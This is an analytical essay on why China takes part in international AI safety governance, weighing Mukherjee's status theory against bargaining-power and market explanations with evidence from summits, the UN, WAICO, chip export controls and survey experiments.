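# What drives China's participation in international AI safety governance: status, fairness and interests

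## What China takes part in, and who decides

International AI safety governance consists of the summits, declarations, institutions and technical standards through which governments try to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Most of it is recent, and very little is binding. The United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the United Nations (UN) agreed on its own AI forum and scientific panel only in 2025.

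China matters to this effort because its companies build some of the world's most capable AI systems. In 2017 its cabinet, the State Council, set the goal of making China a global leader in AI by 2030. Since October 2022 the United States, alongside Japan and the Netherlands, has used export controls to limit China's access to advanced chips. Some of the governments that discuss the dangers of AI with China are therefore also trying to slow its progress in AI.

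China's record in these forums is uneven. It signed the declaration at Bletchley, stayed out of the ministerial statement at the next summit in Seoul, and in July 2026 brought other states together in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). One explanation is that China wants recognition as an equal of the leading powers. Others are that it is pursuing markets, chips and bargaining power, or that it has security concerns, both about the survival of Communist Party rule and about the technology itself. These explanations can overlap. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025) write in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* that Chinese leaders worry about "fair representation in setting global rules" and fear that Western powers are containing China's technology.

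### Five levels of participation

A state can take part in governance to very different degrees, and the degree matters when judging its motives. It can attend, as senior figures from China's AI community did at Bletchley (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It can endorse a text, as China did with the Bletchley Declaration. It can contribute people or money to the work. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for instance, sat on the 24-member expert group that prepared the 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI for UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. A state can also lead, by drafting the text or running the body. China led in 2024, when it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity.

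At the most demanding level, a state accepts a binding limit or otherwise promises to give up something it could otherwise do or have. In trade, for example, World Trade Organization (WTO) rules grant developing countries special concessions, and China has announced that it will not seek new ones in current or future negotiations.

A signature on a voluntary text ranks low on this scale and is weak evidence of motive. If a government motivated only by status and one motivated only by markets would each sign a given declaration nine times in ten, a signature doesn't change the odds between the two explanations. Diplomats also negotiate the hard clauses out of such texts beforehand, so a signature may reflect what the drafters gave up more than what the signatory wanted. A refusal is not much easier to interpret, because a government may object to one clause, to the host or to the other signatories.

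Leading an initiative can also require few concessions. Qiao-Franco and van Beek observed that China's own AI initiatives "do not impose specific commitments or strict rules" but help it claim the moral high ground. A government can give up less freedom by writing a declaration than by accepting one enforceable clause in someone else's treaty.

### The forums

The table sets out the main forums, who makes the rules in each, and how far China goes.

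| Forum | Who sets the rules | China's participation |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety summits (since 2023) | The host government, in negotiation with the states it invites | Attends; endorsed the Bletchley (2023) and Paris (2025) texts, but not the Seoul ministerial statement (2024) |
| Network of government AI safety institutes (2024) | Its founding members, led by the United States | Absent at the founding |
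| UN General Assembly | All member states, with one vote each | Leads on AI capacity-building; endorses the UN's AI forum and scientific panel |
| UNESCO | Its member states | Contributes experts and money; leads on AI in education |
| WAICO (2026) | Its member states, on a Chinese proposal | Leads |
| Technical standards bodies | Governments in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU); national standards bodies in ISO and IEC; engineers and companies in the IEEE | Contributes; leads some projects |
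| Military AI talks | Treaty members, by consensus, in the UN talks on autonomous weapons; host governments at the summits on responsible military AI (REAIM) | Contributes to the UN talks; endorsed the 2023 REAIM text, but not that of 2024 |
| Talks with the United States | The two governments, by agreement | Attends; agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |

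China participates most in bodies where states have formally equal votes or that it proposed itself. At the UN, it also co-chairs, with Zambia, a Group of Friends for cooperation on AI capacity-building. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, counted this group among the informal bodies through which Beijing extends its influence. Qiao-Franco and van Beek thought that, among standards bodies, China favours the ITU, a UN agency in which governments have a larger formal role than in bodies run by engineers and companies. This pattern is consistent with a wish for equal standing, but equally consistent with a preference for bodies in which China can assemble a majority or the state can keep control of its own companies.

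### Who acts for China

"China" in the table refers to several offices. The State Council adopts broad plans, which Qiao-Franco and van Beek likened to wish lists. The ministries have a good deal of discretion in turning these plans into rules.

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs represents China at the UN and publishes its positions. The Ministry of Science and Technology, which oversees research and research ethics, sent a vice-minister to Bletchley. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles commercial uses of AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates online content, has led the drafting of China's AI rules. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) places the CAC directly under the Party's Central Propaganda Department.

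The CAC also works internationally. In November 2024 it set up an AI committee whose members include Chinese companies and executives of IBM, SAP and Cisco. The *South China Morning Post* reported that the CAC released China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, according to IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), and the foreign ministry published the same text on its own site. Technical experts meet their foreign counterparts through other channels, including the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of institutions that its members present abroad as China's AI safety institute.

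The science and industry ministries generally favour lighter rules to help the technology develop, while the CAC favours stricter ones. Qiao-Franco and van Beek found that public backlash against some use of AI gives the regulators more influence, and that foreign competition gives more to the ministries that favour lighter rules. In April 2025, they expected the science and industry ministries to gain influence because growth was weak and there was a sense in China that it had fallen behind the United States after ChatGPT. China may therefore behave differently in two forums partly because a different ministry is in charge of each, in which case a single national motive would explain less of its behaviour than it seems to.

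Analysts disagree about how much the Party leadership decides. Officials in all these ministries are typically Party members, and the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's top body, sets the overall direction. But Qiao-Franco and van Beek concluded that neither President Xi Jinping nor the Party seems to intervene in the details of AI policy. They saw the policy as mainly a response to technical, economic and social problems as these arise. China Media Project instead stressed that the Party's political goals remain central and tightly constrain individual companies and scientists.

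The finding that China's top leaders are hands-off rests largely on evidence from domestic regulation. They are more visible in diplomacy. Xi announced the 2023 Initiative himself. Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in Shanghai in July 2025, and Xi presented the proposal to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies that November, the first time he had done so at a multilateral summit, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). The top leaders probably decide on major diplomatic initiatives and leave the wording of technical standards to others.

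### One word for safety and security

All these offices work with the Chinese word *anquan*, which translates both "safety" and "security". *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (Zhao, 2026), a proposal from a computer scientist at Wuhan University, separates the two by the direction of harm. Safety concerns harm that a system may do to its surroundings through failure, poor design or foreseeable misuse, while security concerns harm that attackers and other threats in the surroundings may do to the system. English-speaking governments treat the choice of word as a choice of policy. In February 2025 the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to stress national security and criminal misuse. The usual Chinese translations of both names use *anquan*.

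Zhao illustrates what gets lost with a self-driving car whose makers claim to have dealt with every identified hazard. That claim fails if an attacker installs a fake software update. Reviewers who see only an "*anquan* problem" may recheck the list of hazards without asking how the makers protect updates.

The word has a broader meaning in politics. Qiao-Franco and van Beek noted that Xi's use of it includes national security, and Chinese regulators apply it to speech. *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traced China's safety standards for generative AI to the leadership's concern about outputs that the Party finds objectionable.

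The ambiguity of *anquan*, which can mean safety or security, makes joint texts easier to agree on because governments with different fears can sign the same sentence, but it leaves unclear what they have agreed to. A Chinese official could report in good faith that China is keeping a pledge on "AI safety", and cite rules that mostly govern political content. Translation can also create differences that mean nothing. The English version of China's 2023 Initiative called for AI to be "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable", while that of its 2025 Action Plan used "safety, reliability, controllability, and fairness". The change from "secure" to "safety" probably reflects two translators' renderings of the same stock phrase rather than a shift in concern from attackers to accidents, since Xi had already asked in 2018 for AI that is *anquan*, reliable and controllable.

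Official use of AI *anquan* has nonetheless broadened. Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, told China Media Project that the Party used to mean mostly ideological and political security by the term, and that its documents from the Third Plenum of July 2024 onwards came closer to the Western concern with catastrophe. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found growing concern about loss of control over AI in the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, alongside an undiminished focus on "information content". Detailed rules lagged behind. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #21*, China's first national standards on AI security dealt with current harms, not the risks of the most advanced systems.

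### What China says it wants

China has set out its position in three main documents. The earliest and most pointed is the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), in which China claimed that all countries, whatever their "size, strength, or social system", have "equal rights to develop and use AI". It asked for more "representation and voice of developing countries" and for "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules". It opposed "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" and the disruption of supply chains through "unilateral coercive measures", a plain reference to export controls. On safety, it proposed testing AI according to its level of risk and ensuring that it "always remains under human control". It also supported talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

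The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), a thirteen-point text issued by the World AI Conference in Shanghai, is milder in tone. It leaves out the phrase "equal rights" and the demand for representation. China and its partners at the conference instead wrote about "equitable and inclusive development", the UN as "the main channel", and helping the Global South (the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America) in "truly accessing and utilizing AI". Most of the points concern infrastructure, data, industry and training, and one concerns AI safety.

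China still claimed equality two months later, when Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu demanded "equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits" at the UN (Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting*, 2025). The earlier conference text was written to attract partners, which may be why it left out complaints.

China repeated the claim in full in June 2026, in the State Council Information Office's white paper on world order as a whole, *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026). "Global governance cannot be dominated by a select few developed nations," the office wrote, and "Developing countries remain underrepresented and their voices insufficiently heard." It called for development to return to "the center of the international agenda" and for AI to be governed "in the spirit of openness, shared outcomes,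 and equal rights". It also urged states to uphold the UN-centred system "instead of reinventing the wheel", and some pages later listed the proposed WAICO among China's contributions. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) describes the white paper as a balancing act between global ambition and financial restraint.

In all three documents, China asks for equality for all countries, or for developing countries as a group, and never for a rank of its own beside the United States. China counts itself a permanent member of the Global South, but it also has a permanent seat on the UN Security Council and is the second-largest contributor to the UN's regular budget, so rules that gave every state an equal voice would not necessarily raise its own rank. Its complaints about supply chains would serve Chinese companies, and its insistence on sovereignty protects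 Party rule, whether or not anyone in Beijing cares about status.

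## The status account: rising powers want an equal part in leading and making rules

China's demands for equal rights and an equal voice on AI fit a broader theory about rising powers, states whose capabilities are approaching those of the leading powers but which did not write the existing rules. In *Ascending Order*, Rohan Mukherjee (2022), a political scientist at the London School of Economics, asked why some rising powers challenge an international order under which they have prospered, while others accept rules that hold them back. He attributed both behaviours to a desire for equal status.

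In his institutional status theory, Mukherjee assumes that rising powers want recognition as equals by the "club" of great powers that runs the international order, in addition to wealth and security. He treats this recognition as something states value for its own sake, and he separates it from the attributes of a great power. A country can have a huge economy and nuclear weapons and still lack status if the club's members do not treat it as one of them.

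### Openness, fairness and four strategies

A rising power's behaviour depends on two features of the institution it faces. One is institutional openness, which Mukherjee defined in LSE Review of Books' *Q&A with Dr Rohan Mukherjee on Ascending Order* as how easily newcomers can become leaders of an institution. A body that lets a state attend meetings and sign agreements, but never chair or draft them, is closed in this sense. Mukherjee gave the International Monetary Fund (IMF) as an example of an open institution, because votes there depend on economic weight, and the UN Security Council as a closed one, because it has no room for new permanent members with a veto.

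Procedural fairness is how impartially an institution treats a rising power compared with the great powers. By this measure, the UN General Assembly, where each country has one vote, is fairer than the Security Council. In a review of *Ascending Order*, John Oates, a political scientist at Florida International University, included consultation in the definition, so that a fair institution makes its decisions together with the states that have an interest in them (Oates 2023).

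The book's theory chapter, *Institutional Status Theory* (2022), derives four strategies from the two variables.

| Can newcomers lead? | Are the rules fair to them? | Strategy | What the rising power does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Cooperate | Follows the rules, including some that hurt its material interests |
| No | Yes | Expand | Tries to widen the criteria for leadership |
| Yes | No | Reframe | Tries to change the rules so that it stands on an equal footing |
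| No | No | Challenge | Breaks the rules, leaves the institution or tries to discredit it |

In the table, a rising power's behaviour depends on whether obeying the rules can earn it equal status. If the club admits new leaders and applies its rules evenly, a rising power can win recognition by acting as a responsible member, so it accepts the material sacrifices the rules require. If the club does neither, obeying would mean accepting a lower rank, so the rising power asserts its status by defying the rules. If the club does only one of these, the rising power has some prospect of equality and pushes to reform whatever stands in the way.

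Unlike explanations based on wealth and security, the theory predicts that a rising power will sometimes accept a bad deal from an institution that treats it as an equal, and sometimes reject a good deal from one that does not.

### Three earlier rising powers

Mukherjee tested this on the United States, Japan and India, following each country on one issue over several decades. Because the country and issue stay the same within each case, it is easier to trace a change in behaviour to a change in the institution. Comparing the United States on shipping law with India on nuclear weapons would make this harder, because the country, issue and institution all differ. Governments, threats and military strength still change over the decades, so the method does not rule out some rival explanations.

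After independence, American leaders copied European practice in the law of the sea to try to join the great powers, according to LSE's *Rising powers and their desire for status* (2022). Mukherjee argued that they changed their strategy after Britain, Russia, Prussia, Austria and France formed the Concert of Europe in 1815 and limited who else could join. The United States proposed a treaty to outlaw private warfare at sea, hoping to gain standing by making a lasting contribution to international law, but the European states rebuffed it. Britain and France later wrote much of what the United States had wanted into the Declaration of Paris of 1856, but added a ban on privateering, in which governments license private ships to attack enemy trade. The United States refused to sign, although Mukherjee thought signing would have been in its interest.

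That last judgment is open to doubt, because a government that cared only about security might also have refused to join the Declaration. The United States had a small navy, and by Mukherjee's own account private ships were its only realistic route to becoming a large naval power. It had been willing to give up privateers if navies also stopped seizing merchant ships, but the Declaration did not offer that exchange.

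Japan provides better evidence, because it accepted a military disadvantage to gain status. At the Washington Conference of 1921–22, it agreed to tighter limits on warships than Britain and the United States did, even though American power threatened its interests in the western Pacific. In return, it sat with them as one of the "Big Three". Then in 1924 the US Congress banned Japanese immigration on racial grounds. Japanese elites concluded that a racist order would never give them a leading place, and Japan eventually broke with the Washington system. Mukherjee gives this account in 9DASHLINE's *In Conversation with Dr Rohan Mukherjee* (2023).

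The insult to Japan in 1924 came from an immigration law, while the naval rules stayed the same. This suggests that a great power can lose a rising power's cooperation in one field by what it does in another. US export controls on chips could affect talks on AI safety in this way. Japan still signed another naval treaty in London in 1930 and did not give notice of leaving the system until 1934. In a review of *Ascending Order*, Steven Ward (2023), a political scientist at Cambridge, found Mukherjee's explanation of the delay persuasive but at odds with Mukherjee's own theory. The explanation is that evidence of exclusion strengthened right-wing groups and militarists against moderates in Tokyo, whereas the theory models each state as a single rational actor without domestic politics. China's competing ministries raise the same difficulty for the theory.

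India took part in the disarmament talks of the 1960s, but the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognized only the five countries that had already tested a bomb as nuclear-weapon states. Critics called this "nuclear apartheid". India did not join the treaty, and in 1974 it set off a nuclear explosion. Mukherjee interprets this as a challenge to a closed and unfair institution, and claims it restored India's status. Ward found no evidence in Mukherjee's book that other states recognized India more afterwards. India also had a security motive, since it had lost a border war to China in 1962 and China had carried out its first nuclear test two years later.

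### How Mukherjee classifies China

The book's chapter on China, *China and the Liberal International Order* (2022), is more tentative than the historical chapters. Mukherjee offered it as a "plausibility probe" and wrote that only further research could settle the matter. Oates noted that it draws mainly on secondary sources, while the historical chapters draw on archives.

Mukherjee told LSE Review of Books that China behaves differently from one institution to the next. It cooperates in the Security Council, the World Trade Organization, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the G20 group of large economies, which it finds relatively open and fair. It seeks reform of the IMF, the World Bank, the UN climate framework and maritime law, where it has partial equality. It challenges human rights institutions, which it considers closed to its leadership and unfair to China in particular.

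The Security Council is on the cooperative list, although Mukherjee also used it as an example of a closed institution. This is because China is already a member and has a veto. Openness and fairness therefore have to be judged by how an institution treats a particular state. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes China as one of five nuclear powers under the same rules that exclude India. That contrast supports the theory, but it equally supports the view that states like treaties that let them keep their weapons. China also did not join until 1992, although the same privileged position had been available to it for more than two decades.

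Some of the classifications are open to question. Maritime law was an area of attempted reform in the LSE interview, but in the 9DASHLINE interview it was grouped with human rights as an area where China seeks to "delegitimise and undermine" the rules. Human rights may not belong in that group either. Rana Siu Inboden studied China's conduct in UN human rights bodies from 1982 to 2017 and found that it had generally accepted the existing rules while working to stop anyone from strengthening them. Her reviewer, Gruffydd-Jones (2023), writes that Beijing "has not yet sought to break up or hollow out the regime".

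At the IMF, a claim to status can be hard to tell from a claim to influence. In April 2025 China's central bank governor, Pan Gongsheng, called for faster reform of the quotas that determine each member's votes, so that emerging and developing economies would have more say (Caixin, *China Renews Calls for IMF Quota Reform*, 2025). China has 6.08 percent of the votes. According to Boston University's *The IMF's 17th General Review of Quotas Needs a New Formula*, a full realignment under the current formula would give China 13.84 percent and leave the United States with 13.99 percent.

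Such a result would come close to the symbolic equality Mukherjee has in mind. It would also more than double China's weight in lending decisions and end the American veto, which requires 15 percent of the vote. Emerging and developing regions outside Asia would lose votes, so China can speak for developing countries on IMF reform and still be one of the few to gain from it.

Mukherjee finds stronger evidence that status motivates China in the institutions it has founded. He told E-International Relations that China bears high costs to create bodies that duplicate existing ones because it can be the highest-ranking member. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), for example, does much the same work as the Asian Development Bank, which has always had a Japanese head. But a new bank also gives its main founder more control over loans, and Mukherjee did not rule out that this control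 alone was worth the cost to Beijing.

In the 9DASHLINE interview, he accepted that China's approach varies with its material interests, the importance of an issue at home and its outside options, meaning what it can get without the institution, as well as with status. He added that explanations based on these other factors tend to overlook status. He also conceded that observers disagree about whether China is still a rising power. He thinks it is in the relevant sense, because its standing relative to the great-power club is unsettled and its leaders still see the United States as the sole hegemon.

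### Other research on status

In *Quest for Status* (2019), Deborah Larson and Alexei Shevchenko developed a related theory about China and Russia. They based it on social identity theory, from social psychology, which explains how people respond to belonging to a low-ranking group. They distinguished three strategies for raising a state's status. In social mobility, a state adopts the practices of the leading powers so that they will admit it. In social competition, it tries to equal or overtake them in something they already value, usually military power. In social creativity, it claims distinction in something else, such as moral leadership.

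China uses all three strategies in AI. Presenting CnAISDA abroad as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes resembles mobility, racing to build better models than American companies is competition, and leading AI capacity-building for the Global South is a form of creativity. Because China does all three at once, the scheme is more useful for describing its diplomacy than for predicting its next step.

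Mukherjee borrowed the same three terms but changed the meanings of two, and Ward thinks the changes made them worse. In psychology, mobility means a person leaving one group for a higher-ranking one, and competition means groups trying to outdo each other at something both value. Mukherjee uses mobility to mean cooperating with an institution, and competition to mean breaking its rules or leaving it. But a state can compete fiercely without breaking any rule, as China does by publishing capable AI models.

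Specialists on China found that status mattered in its foreign policy well before AI became part of it. Yong Deng, in *China's Struggle for Status* (2008), described a government that wanted acceptance as a great power after the Cold War while Western states still treated it as an outsider. Xiaoyu Pu, in *Rebranding China* (2019), showed that Beijing presents itself as a great power to some audiences and as a developing country to others. This would explain how China can call itself a permanent member of the Global South and still expect Washington to treat it as a peer.

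Alastair Iain Johnston's *Social States* (2008), a study of Chinese diplomacy from 1980 to 2000, may offer the best evidence that China will accept military limits for the sake of its standing. Johnston argued that concern for its international image was one reason China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1996, although the ban constrained a nuclear arsenal far smaller than those of the United States and Russia. Brookings' *China, the United States, and the future of a rules-based international order* cites his argument that there are several international orders rather than one, with different rules for arms control, trade, finance and human rights. A finding about one of them does not automatically apply to AI.

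### Survey experiments on fairness

Historians have to infer from documents whether fairness mattered, but survey researchers can test its effect by giving randomly chosen groups different information about an institution's fairness and comparing their answers. Some of these experiments included China.

In *Descriptive Representation in International Organizations*, McDowell, Steinberg and colleagues (2020) asked people in China, Argentina and Turkey about the IMF. The Chinese sample was 2,191 people recruited through an online crowdsourcing service in April 2019. One group read only a basic description of the IMF. A second group also read that recent reforms had moved decision-making power from rich countries towards developing ones. A third read the description and that rich countries hold significantly more power. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 10, how much they agreed that China should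 support the IMF's role in the global economy.

People who had read about the reforms gave scores averaging 0.38 points higher than those who had read about the inequality, and 0.30 points higher than those who had read neither. Reading about the inequality alone did not significantly lower support. In Turkey (1,840 people), the gap between the reform and inequality groups was 0.20 on a five-point scale. In Argentina (1,693 people), it was 0.10 and not statistically significant, but it rose to 0.16 and became significant when the researchers adjusted for age, politics and other characteristics.

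People who had read about the reforms thought the IMF treated borrowers more fairly, and this seemed to explain their greater support. There was little sign that they expected borrowers to get better terms. A later version of the study added South Africa and again found that perceived fairness was what mattered (McDowell, Steinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Developing-Country Representation and Public Attitudes toward International Organizations*). McDowell and colleagues corrected one table in that version because its values for China and Turkey duplicated those of other countries.

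These results support Mukherjee's claim that fairness matters apart from material gain, but the effect is small, under 4 percent of the scale. The respondents were younger and better educated internet users, not diplomats. The question was also about the voice of developing countries in general, so the answers do not show whether people wanted China to rank with the United States.

*Public Opinion on Institutional Designs for the United Nations* shows self-interest more clearly. In this experiment, people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States chose between designs for a reformed UN that differed in nine respects. Their preferences varied with whether a reform would raise or lower their own country's influence.

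People in a leading power can care about fairness too. Brutger's *At What Cost* reports an American survey experiment in which liberals disliked US dominance of international organizations because it made the organizations seem less fair. Equality would not have raised their country's rank, so a demand for fair procedures does not prove a desire for status.

### AI as a matter of status for Beijing

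Evidence that China's leaders connect AI with national standing dates back to the State Council's 2017 AI development plan. China Media Project reads the plan as treating higher international status as the main benefit of AI, with security and economic growth secondary. At a Politburo study session in 2018, Xi Jinping described AI as a "strategic lever" in the global technology race and spoke of its "lead goose effect", a reference to the goose that flies at the front of a flock and sets its course.

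Both statements are about being ahead in technology. In the plan, the State Council described AI as a new focus of international competition and, in the same passage, linked it to national security. A government with no interest in recognition could have written this, because leading in AI also brings growth and military strength. Status in Mukherjee's sense also requires other leading powers to accept China as a co-author of the rules.

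The demand for an equal part in leading and making rules is clearest in the diplomatic texts. China declared its ambition to lead in AI five years before the US restrictions on chips and six years before the first AI safety summit, so that ambition cannot have been a reaction to exclusion. Its explicit demand for equal rules may have been, since it came in October 2023, a year after the chip restrictions.

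China's officials and their advisers sometimes give a commercial reason for taking part in AI safety. According to an expert commentary issued with the Cyberspace Administration's AI safety framework and cited by China Media Project, the framework should win international trust and so help Chinese AI expand abroad. Recognition as a responsible power would also help Chinese AI expand, and it is unclear from the published documents whether Beijing would give up recognition for commercial expansion or the reverse.

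### Objections and replies

Status is such a broad motive that it can seem to explain any behaviour after the fact. An analyst could say that China signs a declaration to earn recognition, refuses to sign one to protest a lack of recognition, and founds its own body to hold first place in it.

Mukherjee answers that an institution's openness and fairness come before a state's behaviour and determine what behaviour to expect. It would weaken the theory if China made real sacrifices to cooperate in a body that barred it from leadership, or resisted one that gave it an equal share in drafting and deciding. But he assesses fairness "from China's perspective". If the only evidence that Beijing finds an institution unfair is that Beijing opposes it, the argument is circular. An observer can avoid this by judging an institution by its rules (who may chair, who writes the first draft, who votes)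 before looking at China's response.

Other critics accept that China wants recognition but think it wants recognition as a means to influence. A state that chairs a meeting controls the agenda, so theories of bargaining power would predict that China asks for the chair whether or not it cares about prestige. Mukherjee's examples often don't show whether states want recognition for its own sake or for the influence it brings. He calls the nationality of the World Bank's president a matter of symbolic equality, but the president also has a say in what the bank does.

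Status and material interest are distinguishable as motives when a state gives up real power for standing, as Japan did with its warships, or turns down a profitable arrangement that would mark it as inferior. Such cases are rare in AI governance, where most texts are voluntary and require very little of their signatories.

Oates suggested that rising powers may instead object to institutions because they find them unjust. He saw some evidence of this in all three of Mukherjee's historical cases, from the monarchical principles of nineteenth-century Europe to the racial discrimination of the 1920s. A state moved by justice alone would want equality for others even if it lost a privilege as a result. China is comfortable with its own veto in the Security Council, which does not suggest that it is moved by justice alone. Mukherjee observes that status is scarce because a club loses prestige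 as it grows. A newly admitted power therefore has a reason to be selective about who joins next.

It is also uncertain whether the strategies work. Status requires recognition by others, and Ward saw no good reason why a state that breaks rules or walks out should win recognition rather than isolation. There is some evidence that leading an institution does bring recognition. In a survey experiment in Brazil and France, Arias and Hulvey (2024) found that Chinese leadership of the UN improved China's reputation but made people see the UN as less legitimate. American leadership of international organizations also made them seem less legitimate. If this holds for AI, China may gain credit by leading a body but may also weaken that body's authority.

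Finally, leaders may want status abroad mainly for its effect on the public at home. Most Chinese people want their country to lead in some way, according to a 2025 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carter Center, but they disagree about whether it should share leadership or dominate (Smeltz, Kafura and colleagues, in *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership*). A seat in an international body may also influence opinion at home. Clark, Mikulaschek and Morse found tentative evidence that Indian media coverage was more positive about the UN, and less critical of India's lack of influence, during India's 2011–12 term on the Security Council.

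Tan, Steinberg and McDowell (2021) report the most direct test in *The Domestic Political Consequences of Global Economic Expansion in Rising Powers*. Between 2019 and 2021 they ran three online experiments in China, each with about 2,800 to 3,100 people, on the Belt and Road investment programme, the AIIB and vaccine aid. Some participants read about the successes of one of these initiatives, some about its failures, and some about neither. All then rated their satisfaction with the central government on an 11-point scale.

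News of failure lowered satisfaction by 0.24 points for Belt and Road and by 0.16 points for each of the other two, though the AIIB result was only marginally significant. The news seemed to lower satisfaction by hurting national pride, and expectations about the economy played little part. News of success had no significant effect, perhaps because state media already report so much of it. The changes are small and the population reports high satisfaction anyway, but they suggest that Chinese leaders have more to lose at home from a visible failure than to gain from another success.

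Prestige at home still depends on foreign recognition, or at least the appearance of it, so the desire for it does not replace status as an explanation, but it does change the kind of status a government would be expected to want. The public can see a summit photograph or a headquarters in Shanghai, but few people will know who drafted which clause. Leaders who mainly wanted prestige at home would insist on the visible honours and care less about a share in the drafting, which is the part of equality that institutional openness is meant to measure.

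## The economic account: markets, chips and bargaining power

Even a government that cared nothing for prestige would join some international bodies and stay out of others, depending on what each one offered and what the government could get elsewhere. The political scientists Kastner, Pearson and Rector built a theory of China's conduct on this calculation, first in a 2016 article and then in the book *China's Strategic Multilateralism* (2018). They used China's bargaining position on each issue to explain why it helps to maintain some international arrangements, leaves others to the established powers, and threatens to undermine still others. Other scholars had looked for the explanation in China's disposition or, like Johnston, in what its diplomats learn by taking part.

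### When China invests, accepts or holds up

The first variable is China's outside option, meaning what it would get without the institution. The second is whether other states see China as indispensable, meaning they expect the institution to fail without China.

| China's outside options | Is China indispensable? | Strategy | What China does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Yes or no | Invest | Puts in money, effort or concessions to support the institution |
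| Good | No | Accept | Lets the established powers carry the costs and shares in the results |
| Good | Yes | Hold up | Withholds support until the others offer concessions |

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI agreement would bring China benefits of 10 and burdens of 4, a net gain of 6. If China could get only 1 without the agreement, a collapse would leave it 5 worse off, so it would have good reason to contribute. If it could get 5 on its own, it would lose only 1. If the other members would lose 8 and could not continue without China, it could demand large concessions for staying. If they could continue without it, threatening to leave would give it no leverage, and it would do best to let them bear the burdens.

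Bargaining power also depends on the other side's alternatives. According to the Graduate Institute Library's *E-book of the Week* (2020), the book by Kastner and colleagues considers the balance between China's outside options and those of the established powers. The side that would suffer more from a breakdown is less able to win concessions from the other.

Phillip Lipscy, a political scientist whom Kastner and colleagues cite repeatedly, explained why states have better outside options on some issues than on others. In *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017), he argued that states can easily bypass an institution if competitors can enter its field with little difficulty and if its usefulness does not depend on everyone belonging to it. An institution that faces competition has to give rising members more say or lose them. He compared the IMF with the World Bank, which have almost the same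 members and similar voting systems. Many banks and governments lend for development, but few can replace the IMF in a financial crisis. As Lipscy expected, Japan rose in rank sooner in the World Bank than in the IMF as its economy grew.

Lipscy's argument offers a material explanation for the AIIB, which Mukherjee treated as evidence of a desire for status. A rich country can enter development lending fairly easily, so China could build its own bank while it waited for votes at the IMF. Parts of AI governance are similarly easy to enter, since China can train foreign officials or share computing power through a new body such as WAICO, whatever other states do. But a technical standard is of little use unless others adopt it, so a country that wants to sell abroad has a strong reason to work inside the existing standards bodies.

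### North Korea as a worked case

Kastner and colleagues applied their theory to the regulation of international finance and to North Korea's nuclear programme, where China's conduct changed between two crises. The United States settled the first crisis in 1994 through a direct deal with North Korea, which froze its reactors in return for fuel oil and a promise of two new reactors. South Korea and Japan agreed to pay most of the cost of the new reactors, and China did not join the consortium that was to build them. China wanted neither a war on its border nor a nuclear-armed neighbour, and others were paying to prevent both. It had a good outside option and its contribution was not essential, so in the theory's terms it accepted.

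The settlement broke down in late 2002. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, the United States refused to negotiate with it one to one, and in March American forces invaded Iraq. If China now left the matter to others, it risked a war or a collapse next door, or a North Korean bomb that might tempt Japan to build its own. Staying out had become a poor option, so China hosted three-party talks in Beijing that April and six-party talks from August.

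North Korea depended heavily on Chinese food and fuel, which made China close to indispensable. China could have used that position to extract concessions, but the theory predicts that it would do so only if it could tolerate the talks failing, and in 2003 it could not. Hosting the talks also brought prestige, but a constant desire for prestige does not explain why China stepped forward in the second crisis after staying back in the first. Washington's more insistent requests for help may be part of the reason. The case supports a material explanation of the timing, but the material interest was mainly security.

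### What China stands to gain and lose in AI

China's most immediate material interest in AI is access to advanced chips. Companies need these chips to train models and run them for customers, so access affects how fast Chinese companies can improve their models and how many users they can serve. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the most capable chips. China's home market for chips is also valuable. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put China's AI market at 50 billion dollars and complained that it was effectively closed to American industry, according to HeadTopics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026).

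China also has an interest in foreign markets for its AI models and infrastructure. Many of its leading developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, adapt and run. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that Chinese developers accounted for about 17 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing such models, in the year to August 2025, compared with just under 16 percent for American developers. Downloads are free, so they are a poor measure of income, but they can lead to sales of cloud services and paid access. Engineers who have built a product on one family of models may also hesitate to switch to another.

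Exporting AI models gives China a commercial reason to take part in safety governance, since foreign buyers and their governments will want some assurance that the models are safe. It also gives China a reason to resist certain rules. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after publishing it, and users can remove its safeguards. If governments required developers to keep control of their most capable models after release, companies that sell access through their own servers could comply more easily than companies that publish the weights. Such a rule could be justified on safety grounds and still harm Chinese exporters more than most of their American competitors.

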